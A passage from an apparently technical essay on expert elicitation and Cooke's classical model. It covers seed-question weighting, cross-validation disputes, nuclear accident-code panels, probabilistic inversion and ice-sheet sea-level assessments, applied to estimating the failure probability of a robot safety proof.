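Colson and Cooke put 80% of the seeds in the training set. Performance weighting then had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of it scoring higher in at least 26 studies would be 0.001. Performance weighting's average advantage fell from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44.

On new questions, performance weighting had a calibration score about 75% of the equal-weight value and an information score about double the equal-weight value. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.5, close to the overall advantage, so performance weighting scored higher entirely because its ranges were narrower.

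Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of them, but its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. They call the lower calibration a modest penalty and add that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. They conclude that the classical model can "boost informativeness substantially without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

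That conclusion seems too generous, because very small test sets shrink the differences between scores. If a combination's misses are independent and fall equally above and below its ranges, an average score of 0.54 on two test questions is what we would expect from 90% ranges that catch 88% of the true answers, and an average of 0.43 from ranges that catch 74%. Studies with more seeds have larger test sets, where the same scores imply better coverage. For five test questions, Cooke's simulations suggest that performance weighting's coverage is a little over 80%. Even so, its 90% ranges probably miss the truth about twice as often as they should.

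Whether that trade is a good one depends on the client. In a combined score, doubling the information fully makes up for halving the calibration. A company planning its stock of spare parts might accept that, but someone who needs an upper limit on ε should not, because a narrow range that lies too low is the dangerous kind of error. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that there is no scientific objection to equal weights if the result is acceptably calibrated. On this evidence, equal weighting is the better default for a safety case, provided seed questions are used to check it. In one Delft panel, on how radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces, equal weighting scored only 0.001, which nobody would have known without the seeds.

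### How many seeds to train on

The size of the advantage also depends on how researchers divide the seeds, as these results from Colson and Cooke's 33 studies show:

| Share of seeds used for training | Average ratio of combined scores, performance to equal | Studies won by performance weighting | Probability of at least that many wins by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 19 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 | 0.04 |
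| 80% | 1.44 | 26 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 | 0.002 |

In 2013 Cooke had recommended putting at least eight questions in the test set, which leaves at most two for training in a typical study with ten seeds. At that share, performance weighting won only 19 of the 33, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke defend the 80% share by arguing that weights from so few seeds are volatile and very different from the weights a client would use. This is a fair point, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the share before seeing the results, and nothing in their paper indicates that they did.

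The advantage grows with the number of training seeds, as it should if the seeds measure real skill. Colson and Cooke say that the growth in this ratio does not depend on the shrinking test set, but some of it might. In Cooke's simulations, a severely overconfident expert's average score was 30% of a perfectly calibrated expert's on ten questions and 46% on five. The same calculation gives 58% for two questions. A smaller test set therefore penalises severe overconfidence less, while the reward for narrow ranges stays the same. The effect is slight for milder overconfidence.

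Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split of the seed questions into training and test sets in 62 studies, so they didn't have to choose what share to train on. Averaged over all splits, performance weighting did better in 45 of the studies. It was most likely to win when the test set had about five more questions than the training set. Its relative advantage declined for very large training sets, although few studies had enough seeds to show this reliably. Colson and Cooke found almost no correlation (0.01) between the number of seeds in a study and the advantage of performance weighting. The advantage correlated most strongly with the best expert's calibration score (0.50), averaging 1.54 in studies where that score was above 0.05 and 1.14 in the rest. Adding seeds therefore seems to help little when a panel has no good expert.

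Cooke and colleagues also point out that cross-validation supports the method, not any particular set of weights. For example, a 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Across the 560 possible training sets of 13 seed questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%. That study would give a client evidence that panels like it usually do well, but much less evidence about the one or two experts whose answers produced its estimate.

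### The dispute over leaving one out

Robert Clemen was the first to test the classical model on questions not used to set its weights. In 2008 he took 14 of the Delft panels, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the prediction for the removed question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels, which is not a statistically significant difference.

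Cooke replied that removing one seed question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on the removed question. He illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and the analyst weights them by the probability each gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight, and the combination gives each side 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives the removed tail only 32%. A removed head also gets 32%. Over all ten tosses, the product of these probabilities is about a hundredth of what equal weights would give.

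The example depends on an exact tie. Consider two tosses of a fair coin, with each toss predicted from the other. Half the time the tosses differ, and each receives a probability of 32%. When they match, each receives 68%. The average is 50%, the same as the analyst would get on average by using one toss to predict a fresh one. So Clemen's method can give a badly misleading result in a single study, but it has no bias of this kind on average over many studies. An 80% split of ten seed questions is also subject to the effect, because it removes two of them.

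Cooke's argument about volatility is stronger. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, the leading expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which of the 23 seed questions was removed. He presents this as a fault in the test, but a client also has reason to worry about the weights themselves if one question can change them so much.

In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) applied the same test to 40 Delft panels and found no significant difference between the two kinds of weighting. A year earlier, on 28 panels, they had found that performance weighting did significantly better. Colson and Cooke object that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from the published ones, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against the standard software. According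 to Colson and Cooke, only Eggstaff's program matches that software exactly, and only after corrections made since publication. Most of the favourable results therefore come from one program and a small group of collaborators.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a more recent study from outside that program, tested a rival way of combining experts on the 45 Delft panels, also leaving out one seed at a time. It used the log-score, which rewards forecasters for the probability density they place on each true answer. It found a probability of 0.999 that the rival was better on average than equal weighting, but only 0.66 that it was better than the classical model. This indirectly suggests that performance weighting did better than equal weighting, even under the procedure that Cooke considers unfair to it.

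Cooke would object to the log-score as well, because it adds up scores question by question. He compares two forecasters who each spread their chances of rain evenly from 5% to 95% over a thousand days. The first forecaster's probabilities match the frequencies of rain exactly. With the second, it rains on every day given more than a 50% chance and on no other day. The second forecaster gets the better score under a standard question-by-question rule, 0.835 to 0.665, even though the stated probabilities are badly wrong. A farmer deciding when to cut hay would also prefer the second. But Cooke's preference for calibration makes sense for ε, because an analyst who has to put a probability into (1 − ε)^n needs that probability to be right.

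### Whether some experts are really better

If experts differed only by luck, there would be no skill to carry over to new questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reshuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, which removed any lasting difference between people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the reshuffled panels' averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

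The very low scores were harder to explain by chance than the very high ones. Seed questions may therefore be more useful for finding experts to distrust than for choosing one to rely on.

The differences in the scrambling test could come from something peculiar to the seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for cross-validation. For example, an expert who once worked with the records behind the seed questions would do well on all of them but might do no better than anyone else on the target questions.

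When seeds share a cause, as those from a single warehouse might, the usual score can count one surprise as many separate errors. In simulations in Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%. Adding more seeds of the same kind helps only partly. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, on a scale that Calleo derives from the experts' own distributions, then no number of seeds is worth more than about 15 independent ones. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seeds, the main estimates were that the seeds were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

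Some of the experts who failed the usual test may therefore have been adequately calibrated. The same problem could also exaggerate skill, because one correct guess about the shared cause would count as several correct answers. To estimate the effect on the weights, Calleo reanalysed the 45 published Delft studies, assuming that ten seeds provide as much information as between eight and five independent ones. More than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

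### Best guesses

The classical model does not score medians on how close they are to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues measured this. Their baseline is an equal-weighted average of the experts' medians. They report that the median of the equal-weighted distribution improved on this baseline by 46%, and the median of the performance-weighted distribution by 65%. These percentages are how much larger the baseline's typical error was, so the two medians reduced that error by 32% and 39%.

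Most of the gain therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the distributions. Weighting by performance reduces the typical error by only about another 12%, measured on the same seed questions that set the weights. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the combined distributions had medians close to 200, whether weighted equally or by performance.

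In Eggstaff's analysis of 62 studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions on questions not used to set the weights. Those predictions reuse the same seed questions in different splits, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

### When the real answers arrived

Cooke says the target quantities were later observed "in a few studies" but does not give a number. Cooke and Goossens report the outcome in detail for one panel with separate seeds and targets. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a Dutch property investor answered 16 seed questions about quarterly office rents in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. The targets included the rents of buildings that the firm managed, and after a year the analysts could check 15 of these rents.

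On the seeds, performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager and had a calibration score of 0.33, while equal weighting scored 0.056. With the 15 targets added, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. We would expect this pattern if performance weighting transferred to new questions, but the test is not clean because the second pair of scores was calculated with all 31 quantities as seeds. The rents also moved together, which is the problem Calleo describes. On the original seeds, the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the truth, so a client who wanted only a best guess would have had no reason to prefer the manager.

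A panel of options traders predicted the opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange from the previous day's close. Their combined forecasts were very well calibrated but did not beat a predictor based on historical averages. The study could not test whether performance on seed questions carries over to target questions, because the seeds were the targets. Every question was also a seed in three other Delft panels.

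The evidence that performance weighting transfers to new questions within an established field therefore comes almost entirely from using experts' scores on some seed questions to predict their scores on others. This evidence is good enough to justify asking seed questions and giving less weight to an expert whose ranges miss most of the answers. It gives weaker support for relying on the top scorer alone, since performance weighting lost some accuracy even on new questions from the same list. The Dutch rents were an easier case than ε because the targets were the same kind of quantity as the seeds and the experts had years of figures to learn from.

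## Nuclear safety: asking experts about the error of a model

The planners of a radioactive waste repository have no such record to learn from. According to Edoardo Tosoni of Aalto University, they have to predict how water will carry radioactive material through rock over periods that may last a million years. Nobody can wait that long to check the prediction, and specialists disagree about which model of the rock to use.

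*Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts* (Zio and Apostolakis, 1996) describes two ways for experts to express doubt about a model. They can draw up a set of plausible models and judge how likely each one is to hold, or choose one reference model and judge how far its predictions are from the truth. The case study concerned rival models of groundwater in fractured tuff, a volcanic rock, above the water table. Water in this rock may seep slowly through the pores or run much faster along the cracks.

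Zio and Apostolakis treated both methods as ways to test how much an answer depends on the choice of model (sensitivity analysis) and to help structure the questions put to experts. These aims are more modest than supplying a value for ε.

### Probabilities for rival models

In the first method, experts give a probability pᵢ to each model Mᵢ, and the analyst averages the models' predictions:

P(X) = Σ pᵢ P(X | Mᵢ), where Σ pᵢ = 1.

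In an invented example, the probability that contaminated water reaches a well within 10,000 years is 0.1% under a seepage model and 20% under a fracture model. If the experts are 90% confident in the seepage model and give the fracture model the other 10%, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the fracture model, which the experts think is less likely to be right. An analyst who used only the seepage model would have reported about a twentieth of that risk.

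The result therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats a minority view. Zio and Apostolakis used a framework that a committee on earthquake hazards had proposed, and Cooke and Goossens quote that committee's guidance on representing the whole expert community. The committee suggests that an outlier's position in a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose four experts are sure of the seepage model and one is sure of the fracture model. P(X) is 4.1% if the outlier gets a weight of 1/5, and 0.3% if the weight is 1/100. The lower figure may accurately describe the profession's opinion, but the outlier may also be the only person on the panel who has noticed what the standard model leaves out.

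Because the probabilities must sum to one, the method has no place for a model that nobody has listed. Water might reach the well through an old borehole that appears in neither model, for example, and the calculation would give this no weight at all. The obvious repair is to set aside a remainder r:

P(X) = (1 − r) Σ pᵢ P(X | Mᵢ) + r P(X | no listed model holds).

This is the formula from Ord and colleagues again, with A now meaning that one of the listed models holds. With r at 5%, the first term is about 2%. Nobody can calculate the last factor, because there is no model to calculate it from, so the second term could be anything from 0 to 5%. The total therefore lies between 2% and 7%.

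The remainder matters even more for a safety proof. Suppose engineers verify that the warehouse robot's controller is safe in ten rival world models. Every P(X | Mᵢ) is then zero, so the risk is at most r, however the experts divide the probability among the ten. An eleventh model would reduce r only if it covered something that the other ten omit. If the ten models differ in how people walk but all assume that the sensors are clean, they provide little more protection than one.

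A panel would need some basis for r, and the best is probably a record of past omissions. The record could also provide seed questions, such as "Of the last 50 robot accidents in which investigators established the cause, how many had a cause that was missing from the site's list of hazards?" The answers would show whether the experts have a realistic idea of how often such lists omit the cause of an accident. They would be much weaker evidence about the list for this robot, and a record of 50 accidents cannot support a remainder of one in a million.

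The meaning of the pᵢ is also unclear. No model of a mountain is true in every detail, so each model has zero probability of being true. The experts might instead be giving the probability that each model is the best on the list. Those probabilities sum to one, but they don't belong in the formula, because the best model can still make wrong predictions. Suppose one model predicts that water will take 1,000 years to reach the well, another predicts 10,000 years, and the real time is 300 years. The first model is the best available, but it wrongly predicts that no water will arrive within 500 years.

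Or they might mean that a model is adequate for the decision. The formula is then roughly right, but two models can be adequate at once, so the probabilities no longer have to sum to one.

Adequacy works better for world models that overapproximate. A model that lets people move at up to eight metres a second includes everything in an otherwise identical model with a limit of three, so the wider model is adequate whenever the narrower one is. The analyst can therefore ask experts for a rising series of probabilities, perhaps 90% that nothing relevant to safety will fall outside the narrow model and 99% for the wide one. The experts don't have to choose between rival models, and the remaining 1% is the probability that something relevant to safety will fall outside even the wide model. The operator can claim the 99% only if the controller also passes in the wide model.

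### Adjusting the predictions of one model

In the second method, the analyst takes the reference model's prediction Y\* and corrects it by an uncertain amount E, which either multiplies the prediction or is added to it:

Y = Y\* × E, or Y = Y\* + E.

The experts provide a distribution for E. Suppose the reference model predicts a travel time of 10,000 years, and the experts give E a median of 0.5 and a 90% range from 0.05 to 5. The median travel time is then 5,000 years, with a 90% range from 500 to 50,000.

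E covers every source of error at once, so nobody has to list the alternatives or say that any model is true. E also suits the classical model, because the ratio of a measurement to a prediction can be observed wherever people have used the predictive model before. The Dutch dike panel assessed such a ratio.

Unlisted models are still a problem, but now in the tail of E. For water to arrive within ten years, E must be below 0.001. A lognormal curve fitted to the experts' three quantiles gives this a probability of about 4.5 in a million. A curve with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, on a logarithmic scale) matches the same quantiles and gives 0.4%, nearly 900 times as much. Nothing the experts have said favours either curve.

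Multiplying the predicted accident risk by an error factor E doesn't work with a proof, because the verified world model predicts no accidents and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If E is added instead, it is just the unknown risk itself. The panel would have to adjust a physical prediction on which the proof depends. Say the world model predicts that the robot will stop within 0.8 metres, and the proof requires it to stop within 1.2. The proof then fails if E exceeds 1.5. If experts give E a median of 1 and a 95% quantile of 1.2, the chance of E exceeding 1.5 is about one in 8,000, assuming a lognormal distribution.

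That figure could describe either aleatory uncertainty, which is variation from one occasion to the next, or epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about something fixed. Zio and Apostolakis stress that both of their methods require a clear distinction between the two. If E varies independently from stop to stop, the robot has about a 72% chance of overrunning at least once in 10,000 stops. If E is a fixed property of the floor that nobody has measured, the robot has a one in 8,000 chance of overrunning at every stop, and otherwise it never overruns. An error at some step differs from a flaw present from the start in the same way. The analyst therefore has to ask the panel which kind of uncertainty it means.

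### The joint study of accident codes

The largest nuclear study of this kind examined the consequences of an accident. By 1990 the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each sponsored a computer code, COSYMA and MACCS respectively, to estimate the effects of a release from a nuclear plant. The developers of earlier versions had supplied most of the probability distributions for the uncertain inputs themselves. As Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000) explain in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, the two commissions wanted specialists in the science behind each code to provide these distributions, and began a joint project in 1991.

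Eight joint panels answered 1,920 questions. The questions covered how a plume spreads through the air and settles, how radioactive material behaves on the ground and in food, the doses people receive inside the body, and early and late effects on health. The Europeans later ran a ninth panel alone, on countermeasures. After training, the experts had six to ten weeks to prepare. Most panels then met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers, and each expert gave final answers in a private session with two interviewers.

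The questions followed the observability rule by asking about measurable quantities. The experts could use any models they liked, not just those in the codes, but in practice their methods overlapped a good deal. The plume experts generally took their medians from the Gaussian plume model, the standard textbook description. The experts on late health effects all relied heavily on the same records of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, and their median cancer risks were close for most organs. Experts who rely on the same model or data in this way can agree closely and still share an error.

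Seed questions provide a check on that. Cooke and Goossens list the scores for seven sets of assessments from the study:

| Subject | Experts scored | Seeds | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transport in animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
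| Transport in soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Internal dose | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

All these scores come from the seeds that set the performance weights, so the last column favours performance weighting. Equal weighting had no such advantage, and it failed a 5% test in three of the seven cases. The project nevertheless weighted its experts equally, "for programmatic reasons", in the words of Goossens and colleagues. Cooke and Goossens link this choice to how the panels were balanced between stakeholder groups. In 2013 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories returned to the elicitations for the American regulator, in *Synthesis of Distributions Representing Important Non-Site-Specific Parameters in Off-Site Consequence Analyses* (Bixler, Clauss and Morrow).

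The failure on dry deposition looks like a shared error, because 13 of the 14 true values lay above the equal-weighted median. If the medians had been right and the seeds independent, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in about one panel in 550. The seeds were deposition velocities from experiments that did not match the particle sizes, wind speeds and surfaces the study needed. The panel may therefore have underestimated how fast particles settle, or it may have been right about the targets and wrong only about these experiments. One expert avoided this error and received all the weight under performance weighting.

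None of the four experts in the soil panel did well. Cooke and Goossens reanalysed the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to bad luck and the small number of experts. Luck is plausibly part of the explanation, since only about a quarter of the experts in the 49 later studies passed a 5% test, and at that rate four experts chosen at random would all fail about 30% of the time. But these four failed by a very wide margin. The seed questions were useful here mainly as a warning against using the panel's estimates at all.

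### From plume widths to parameters

The codes could not use the experts' answers directly. In the case of plume spread, the model is a power law,

σ(z) = A z^B,

where σ measures the sideways spread of the plume at a distance z downwind, and A and B depend on the stability of the air. A code needs a joint distribution for A and B, but A is measured in metres to the power 1 − B and has no physical meaning that an expert could have an opinion about. The analysts therefore asked about σ and worked backwards, a procedure they called probabilistic inversion. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Cooke, explains it with this example:

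1. The experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for σ at five distances, from 500 metres to 30 kilometres, and the analyst combines them.
2. The analyst takes various combinations of these quantiles and finds the A and B that come closest to each. A curve through the combined medians at 1 and 10 kilometres, for instance, has A = 0.48 and B = 0.85. It gives 95 metres at 500 metres, the same as the experts' median, and about 3,100 metres at 30 kilometres, where their median was 2,820.
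3. The analyst draws many more pairs of values from the region around these solutions (Kraan used 900) and calculates the five widths for each pair.
4. The analyst gives every pair x a probability f(x), chosen so that the widths at each distance fall into the experts' four bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Many choices of f can satisfy this. The analyst takes the one that departs least from a starting distribution λ, which means minimising Σ f(x) ln(f(x)/λ(x)).
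5. The analyst runs the weighted pairs through the power law and compares the result with what the experts said.

For neutral weather the match was very good, as these widths in metres show:

| Distance | Experts' 5%, 50% and 95% | After inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 33, 95, 195 | 34, 96, 194 |
| 3 km | 175, 446, 1,040 | 177, 453, 1,030 |
| 30 km | 1,100, 2,820, 8,250 | 1,110, 2,830, 8,170 |

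The parameters are much less certain than this agreement suggests. When Kraan changed the starting distribution for A from uniform to logarithmic, the median of A fell from 0.42 to 0.17, but the widths still matched the experts' quantiles. Five runs with different random selections in step 2 gave 5% quantiles for A between 0.001 and 0.02. These differences hardly affect predictions at the five distances, because a change in B offsets a change in A, but they could matter well beyond 30 kilometres.

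Kraan points out that the resulting distribution includes model uncertainty as well as parameter uncertainty. The power law doesn't come from physical theory, and it leaves out wind variation, plume meander and ground roughness. Experts who have these in mind give wider ranges, which inversion converts into a wider spread for A and B. The code's users benefit without changing the code, which the uncertainty analyst has no authority to do, according to the Cooke and Goossens guide. But every simulated plume still follows some power law, so the simulation will never produce a plume that stays narrow for ten kilometres and then fans out abruptly when the wind turns, however wide the distributions are.

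### When no parameters fit

Sometimes no distribution of parameter values can reproduce the experts' answers, which is evidence against the model itself. Suppose the robot's world model calculates stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration, so that doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The experts are 90% sure that the stopping distance is between 0.45 and 0.55 metres at 1 m/s, and 90% sure that it is between 1.2 and 1.4 metres at 2 m/s. Their answers imply a probability of at least 80% that both ranges are right. In the model that probability is zero for any distribution of a, because a distance in the first range implies 1.8 to 2.2 metres at the higher speed.

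The formula omits the delay before the brakes act. With a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, the distances are 0.5 and 1.3 metres, and the experts' answers make sense. Asking the panel only for a range of values for *a*, or only about one speed, would not have exposed the omission.

A failed inversion doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. Kraan warns that the analyst may have sampled too narrow a set of parameter values, and he developed a version of the procedure that uses the failed fit to choose which values to try next. Only a failure that persists after this search counts against the model. The result also depends on the software. An earlier program, PARFUM, fits each observable separately and averages the results, so it almost always produces an answer. Its successor, PREJUDICE, has to match all the observables at once and sometimes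 can't. Kraan prefers PREJUDICE for its closer fit and regards its failures as a handicap, but those failures make it more useful for finding errors in a world model.

The analyst would ask the panel about several outcomes that the world model predicts, under conditions different enough to test its structure. If no distribution over the model's parameters fits the panel's answers, the engineers should revise the model before estimating ε. If one does fit, the analyst can use it to calculate the probability that the real parameters lie outside the limits assumed in the proof, for example that the deceleration is below three metres per second squared. That probability is one component of the risk that the model is flawed from the start.

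A good fit provides little evidence about the other components. It shows that the model can reproduce the experts' beliefs about the outcomes in the questions, and experts who learned the subject from the same model will tend to confirm it. No number of answers about braking could reveal that the engineers had left forklifts out of the warehouse model.

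## Ice sheets: expert judgment where the models omit processes

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, knowingly left fast changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets out of its sea-level projections. Researchers understood these changes too poorly to model them, as de Vries and van de Wal (2015) recount in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*. Meanwhile, observers were finding that glaciers in south-east Greenland were retreating rapidly. The two ice sheets could raise the sea by about 65 metres if they melted completely, so a planner designing a sea wall needs some allowance for what the models leave out.

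### The two panels

In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) tried to supply that allowance with the classical model. They invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Each expert gave quantiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would be adding to sea level in 2100.

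The weights came from only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall say they would have liked more. One was about the average climatic balance (roughly, snow gained minus ice melted) of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010. Four questions are a very weak test, because an expert could still get a calibration score of 0.25 when two of the four answers fell outside their 90% ranges, one above and one below.

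Bamber, Oppenheimer, Kopp, Aspinall and Cooke repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2018 and reported it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Thirteen experts met in Washington and nine near London. One of the 13 was Rob DeConto, whose model of collapsing ice cliffs had produced some of the highest projections in the field. The team discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the framework or the baseline, and scored the other 20 on 16 seed questions.

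For each ice sheet, the experts assessed snow accumulation, melting at the surface and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for two scenarios, in which global temperature levels off in 2100 at either 2°C or 5°C above its pre-industrial level. The 2013 panel's main results instead reflect the experts' own expectations about the climate, with a pooled estimate of 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The ice sheets' combined contributions to sea level by 2100, in centimetres, were as follows:

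| Panel and scenario | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, experts' own view of warming | 10 | 29 | 84 |
| 2019, +2°C | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 2019, +5°C | 7 | 51 | 178 |

Two experts held 58% of the weight on the 2019 panel. Calibration scores ranged from 0.52 to about one in 70 million, and the usual optimisation would have given those two all the weight. To represent more of the panel, the team instead set the cutoff at 0.01, which gave weight to eight experts. The cross-validation described earlier showed that the optimised weights also depended heavily on the choice of seed questions.

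Performance weighting also lowered the upper tail. Bamber and colleagues give results for 5°C of warming that treat the processes as independent and leave out about 8 centimetres for the trend already under way. The 95th percentile was 177 centimetres with all 20 experts weighted equally, and 130 with the weight on the two who scored best. An earlier trial with nine experts, for 3°C of warming, showed a similar drop, from 112 to 72. A planner who uses the lower figure assumes that the two experts' scores are relevant to the far future of the ice.

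### Extremes that arrive together

In 2013 the analysts chose the correlations between the ice sheets, but in 2018 the team asked the experts, with questions such as "If discharge from Greenland turns out to be above your 95% value, what is the probability that surface melting will be above its 95% value too?" The answer is 5% if the processes are unrelated, and much higher if strong warming would drive both to extremes. This link at the extremes is called tail dependence. A multivariate normal distribution, the standard way to model correlated quantities, cannot represent it because the link between two variables disappears at the extremes.

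Including the experts' answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The effect can be far larger for rarer events. Suppose an analyst adds ten normally distributed quantities and assumes they are independent, when each pair actually has a correlation of 0.5. A total with a true probability of about one in 740 will then appear to have a probability of one in a trillion. An analyst can make the same mistake when calculating ε by multiplying the probabilities that separate assumptions of a world model will fail.

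### The analysts' share of the tail

The 84 centimetres in the first row of the table depends on choices that no expert made. The experts had given rates for the year 2100. To obtain a total, Bamber and Aspinall fitted a lognormal curve to the weighted answers for each ice sheet, combined the three, and assumed that the rate would rise in a straight line from its recent value. De Vries and van de Wal varied some of these steps, reading some of the data off published graphs, and got very different 95th percentiles:

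| Treatment of the 2012 answers | 95th percentile by 2100 (cm) |
|---|---|
| As published | 84 |
| Lognormal curves passing exactly through all three quantiles | 117 |
| Lognormal curves with the lowest possible rate set at −3 mm a year | 70 |
| A "consensus" method that treats all experts equally | 53 |

A lognormal curve needs a lowest possible rate, and nobody had asked the experts for one. Changing this minimum barely moves the median but has a surprisingly large effect on the length of the upper tail.

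Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that the consensus method is an unorthodox way of averaging quantiles and had done badly on the seed questions of other panels. This is a good reason to reject the 53 centimetres. They said of the curves that their software had not required them to choose a minimum, and acknowledged that other choices were possible. The remaining estimates range from 70 to 117 centimetres, all from the same weighted answers.

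In their *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal pointed out that the analysts could also have asked for the total, to test the reconstruction. They added that only five of the 13 experts had received enough weight to affect the result. Neither complaint is unique to Bamber and Aspinall's study. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* used the inversion procedure from the nuclear studies to fit an Antarctic model to experts' ranges, and its projections also depended heavily on which curve represented those ranges, especially in the tails.

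Between 2010 and 2012, the 2013 panel's 95th percentile estimate for West Antarctica also rose, from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while its central estimate hardly changed. Bamber and Aspinall took this as a sign that more experts now thought the ice sheet could become unstable this century.

### Reading the gap as model error

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment, published in 2013, was the standard reference when the second panel met. It projected the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise using process models, which simulate the physics of the ice, and its authors' consensus judgment. For high emissions, it put the median contribution by 2100 at 19 centimetres and the top of the "likely" range at 35. *Iceman Cometh*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, reports corresponding figures of 49 and 102 centimetres from the second panel's answers, adapted to the same warming. The IPCC gave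 no 95th percentile to compare with the panel's.

This gap can be turned into a rough estimate of how far the panel distrusted the earlier assessment. Let b be the probability that the assessment gives to a rise above some level, a the panel's probability for the same event, and q the probability that the assessment has left out something important. If the panel accepted the assessment in all other respects, then

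a = (1 − q)b + qc,

where c is the chance of such a rise if something is missing. Since c can't exceed 1,

q ≥ (a − b)/(1 − b).

For a rise above 49 centimetres, a is 50%. If 35 centimetres is the assessment's 83rd percentile, b is at most 17%, so q is at least 40%. But the IPCC's "likely" means only that the range has at least a 66% chance of being right. Even if the other 34% all lay above the range, b would be at most 34% and q at least 24%.

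No expert on the panel stated a figure like this, and part of the gap must reflect five years of new research. The calculation also compares two groups of experts, since the assessment was not purely a model result. But it shows that an elicited distribution can contain a judgment about a model's omissions even when nobody asked for one. The figure is a value for q, the term used in safety proofs for the probability of a flaw present from the start, and is far higher than one in a million.

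Process models also produced widely differing projections of sea-level rise from Antarctica. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* compares several for 2100. Little and colleagues (2013) had an upper limit of 13 centimetres, Ritz and colleagues (2015) of 30, and Golledge and colleagues (2015) of 39. But DeConto and Pollard (2016) had mean values of 64 or 105, depending on how far above today's level they required the sea to have been in the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. The emissions scenarios differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. For 5°C of warming, the second panel's 95th percentile was 91 centimetres for West Antarctica alone.

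DeConto and Pollard's results were so high because their model included marine ice cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back much of Antarctica's ice. If a shelf breaks up, it may expose a cliff too tall to bear its own weight. The cliff then collapses and may expose a taller one behind it, and the retreat continues. Bamber and colleagues compared their panel's estimates with those from a statistical imitation of this model, run with and without cliff collapse. The panel's range for Antarctica was higher than the results without cliff collapse, but its median and 95th percentile were well below the results with it. We would expect this pattern if the experts gave the process some chance of being real, though it doesn't prove they reasoned this way.

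### What a question about Iceland can test

The seed questions covered facts that glaciologists had measured or were about to measure, while the target questions covered the ice sheets in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under warming that nobody has observed them undergo. Good satellite records cover only about 25 years, which is too short to separate a long-term trend from natural variation. The second team asked its 22 experts whether a long-term trend or natural variation explained the recent losses in West Antarctica, and their answers split almost evenly.

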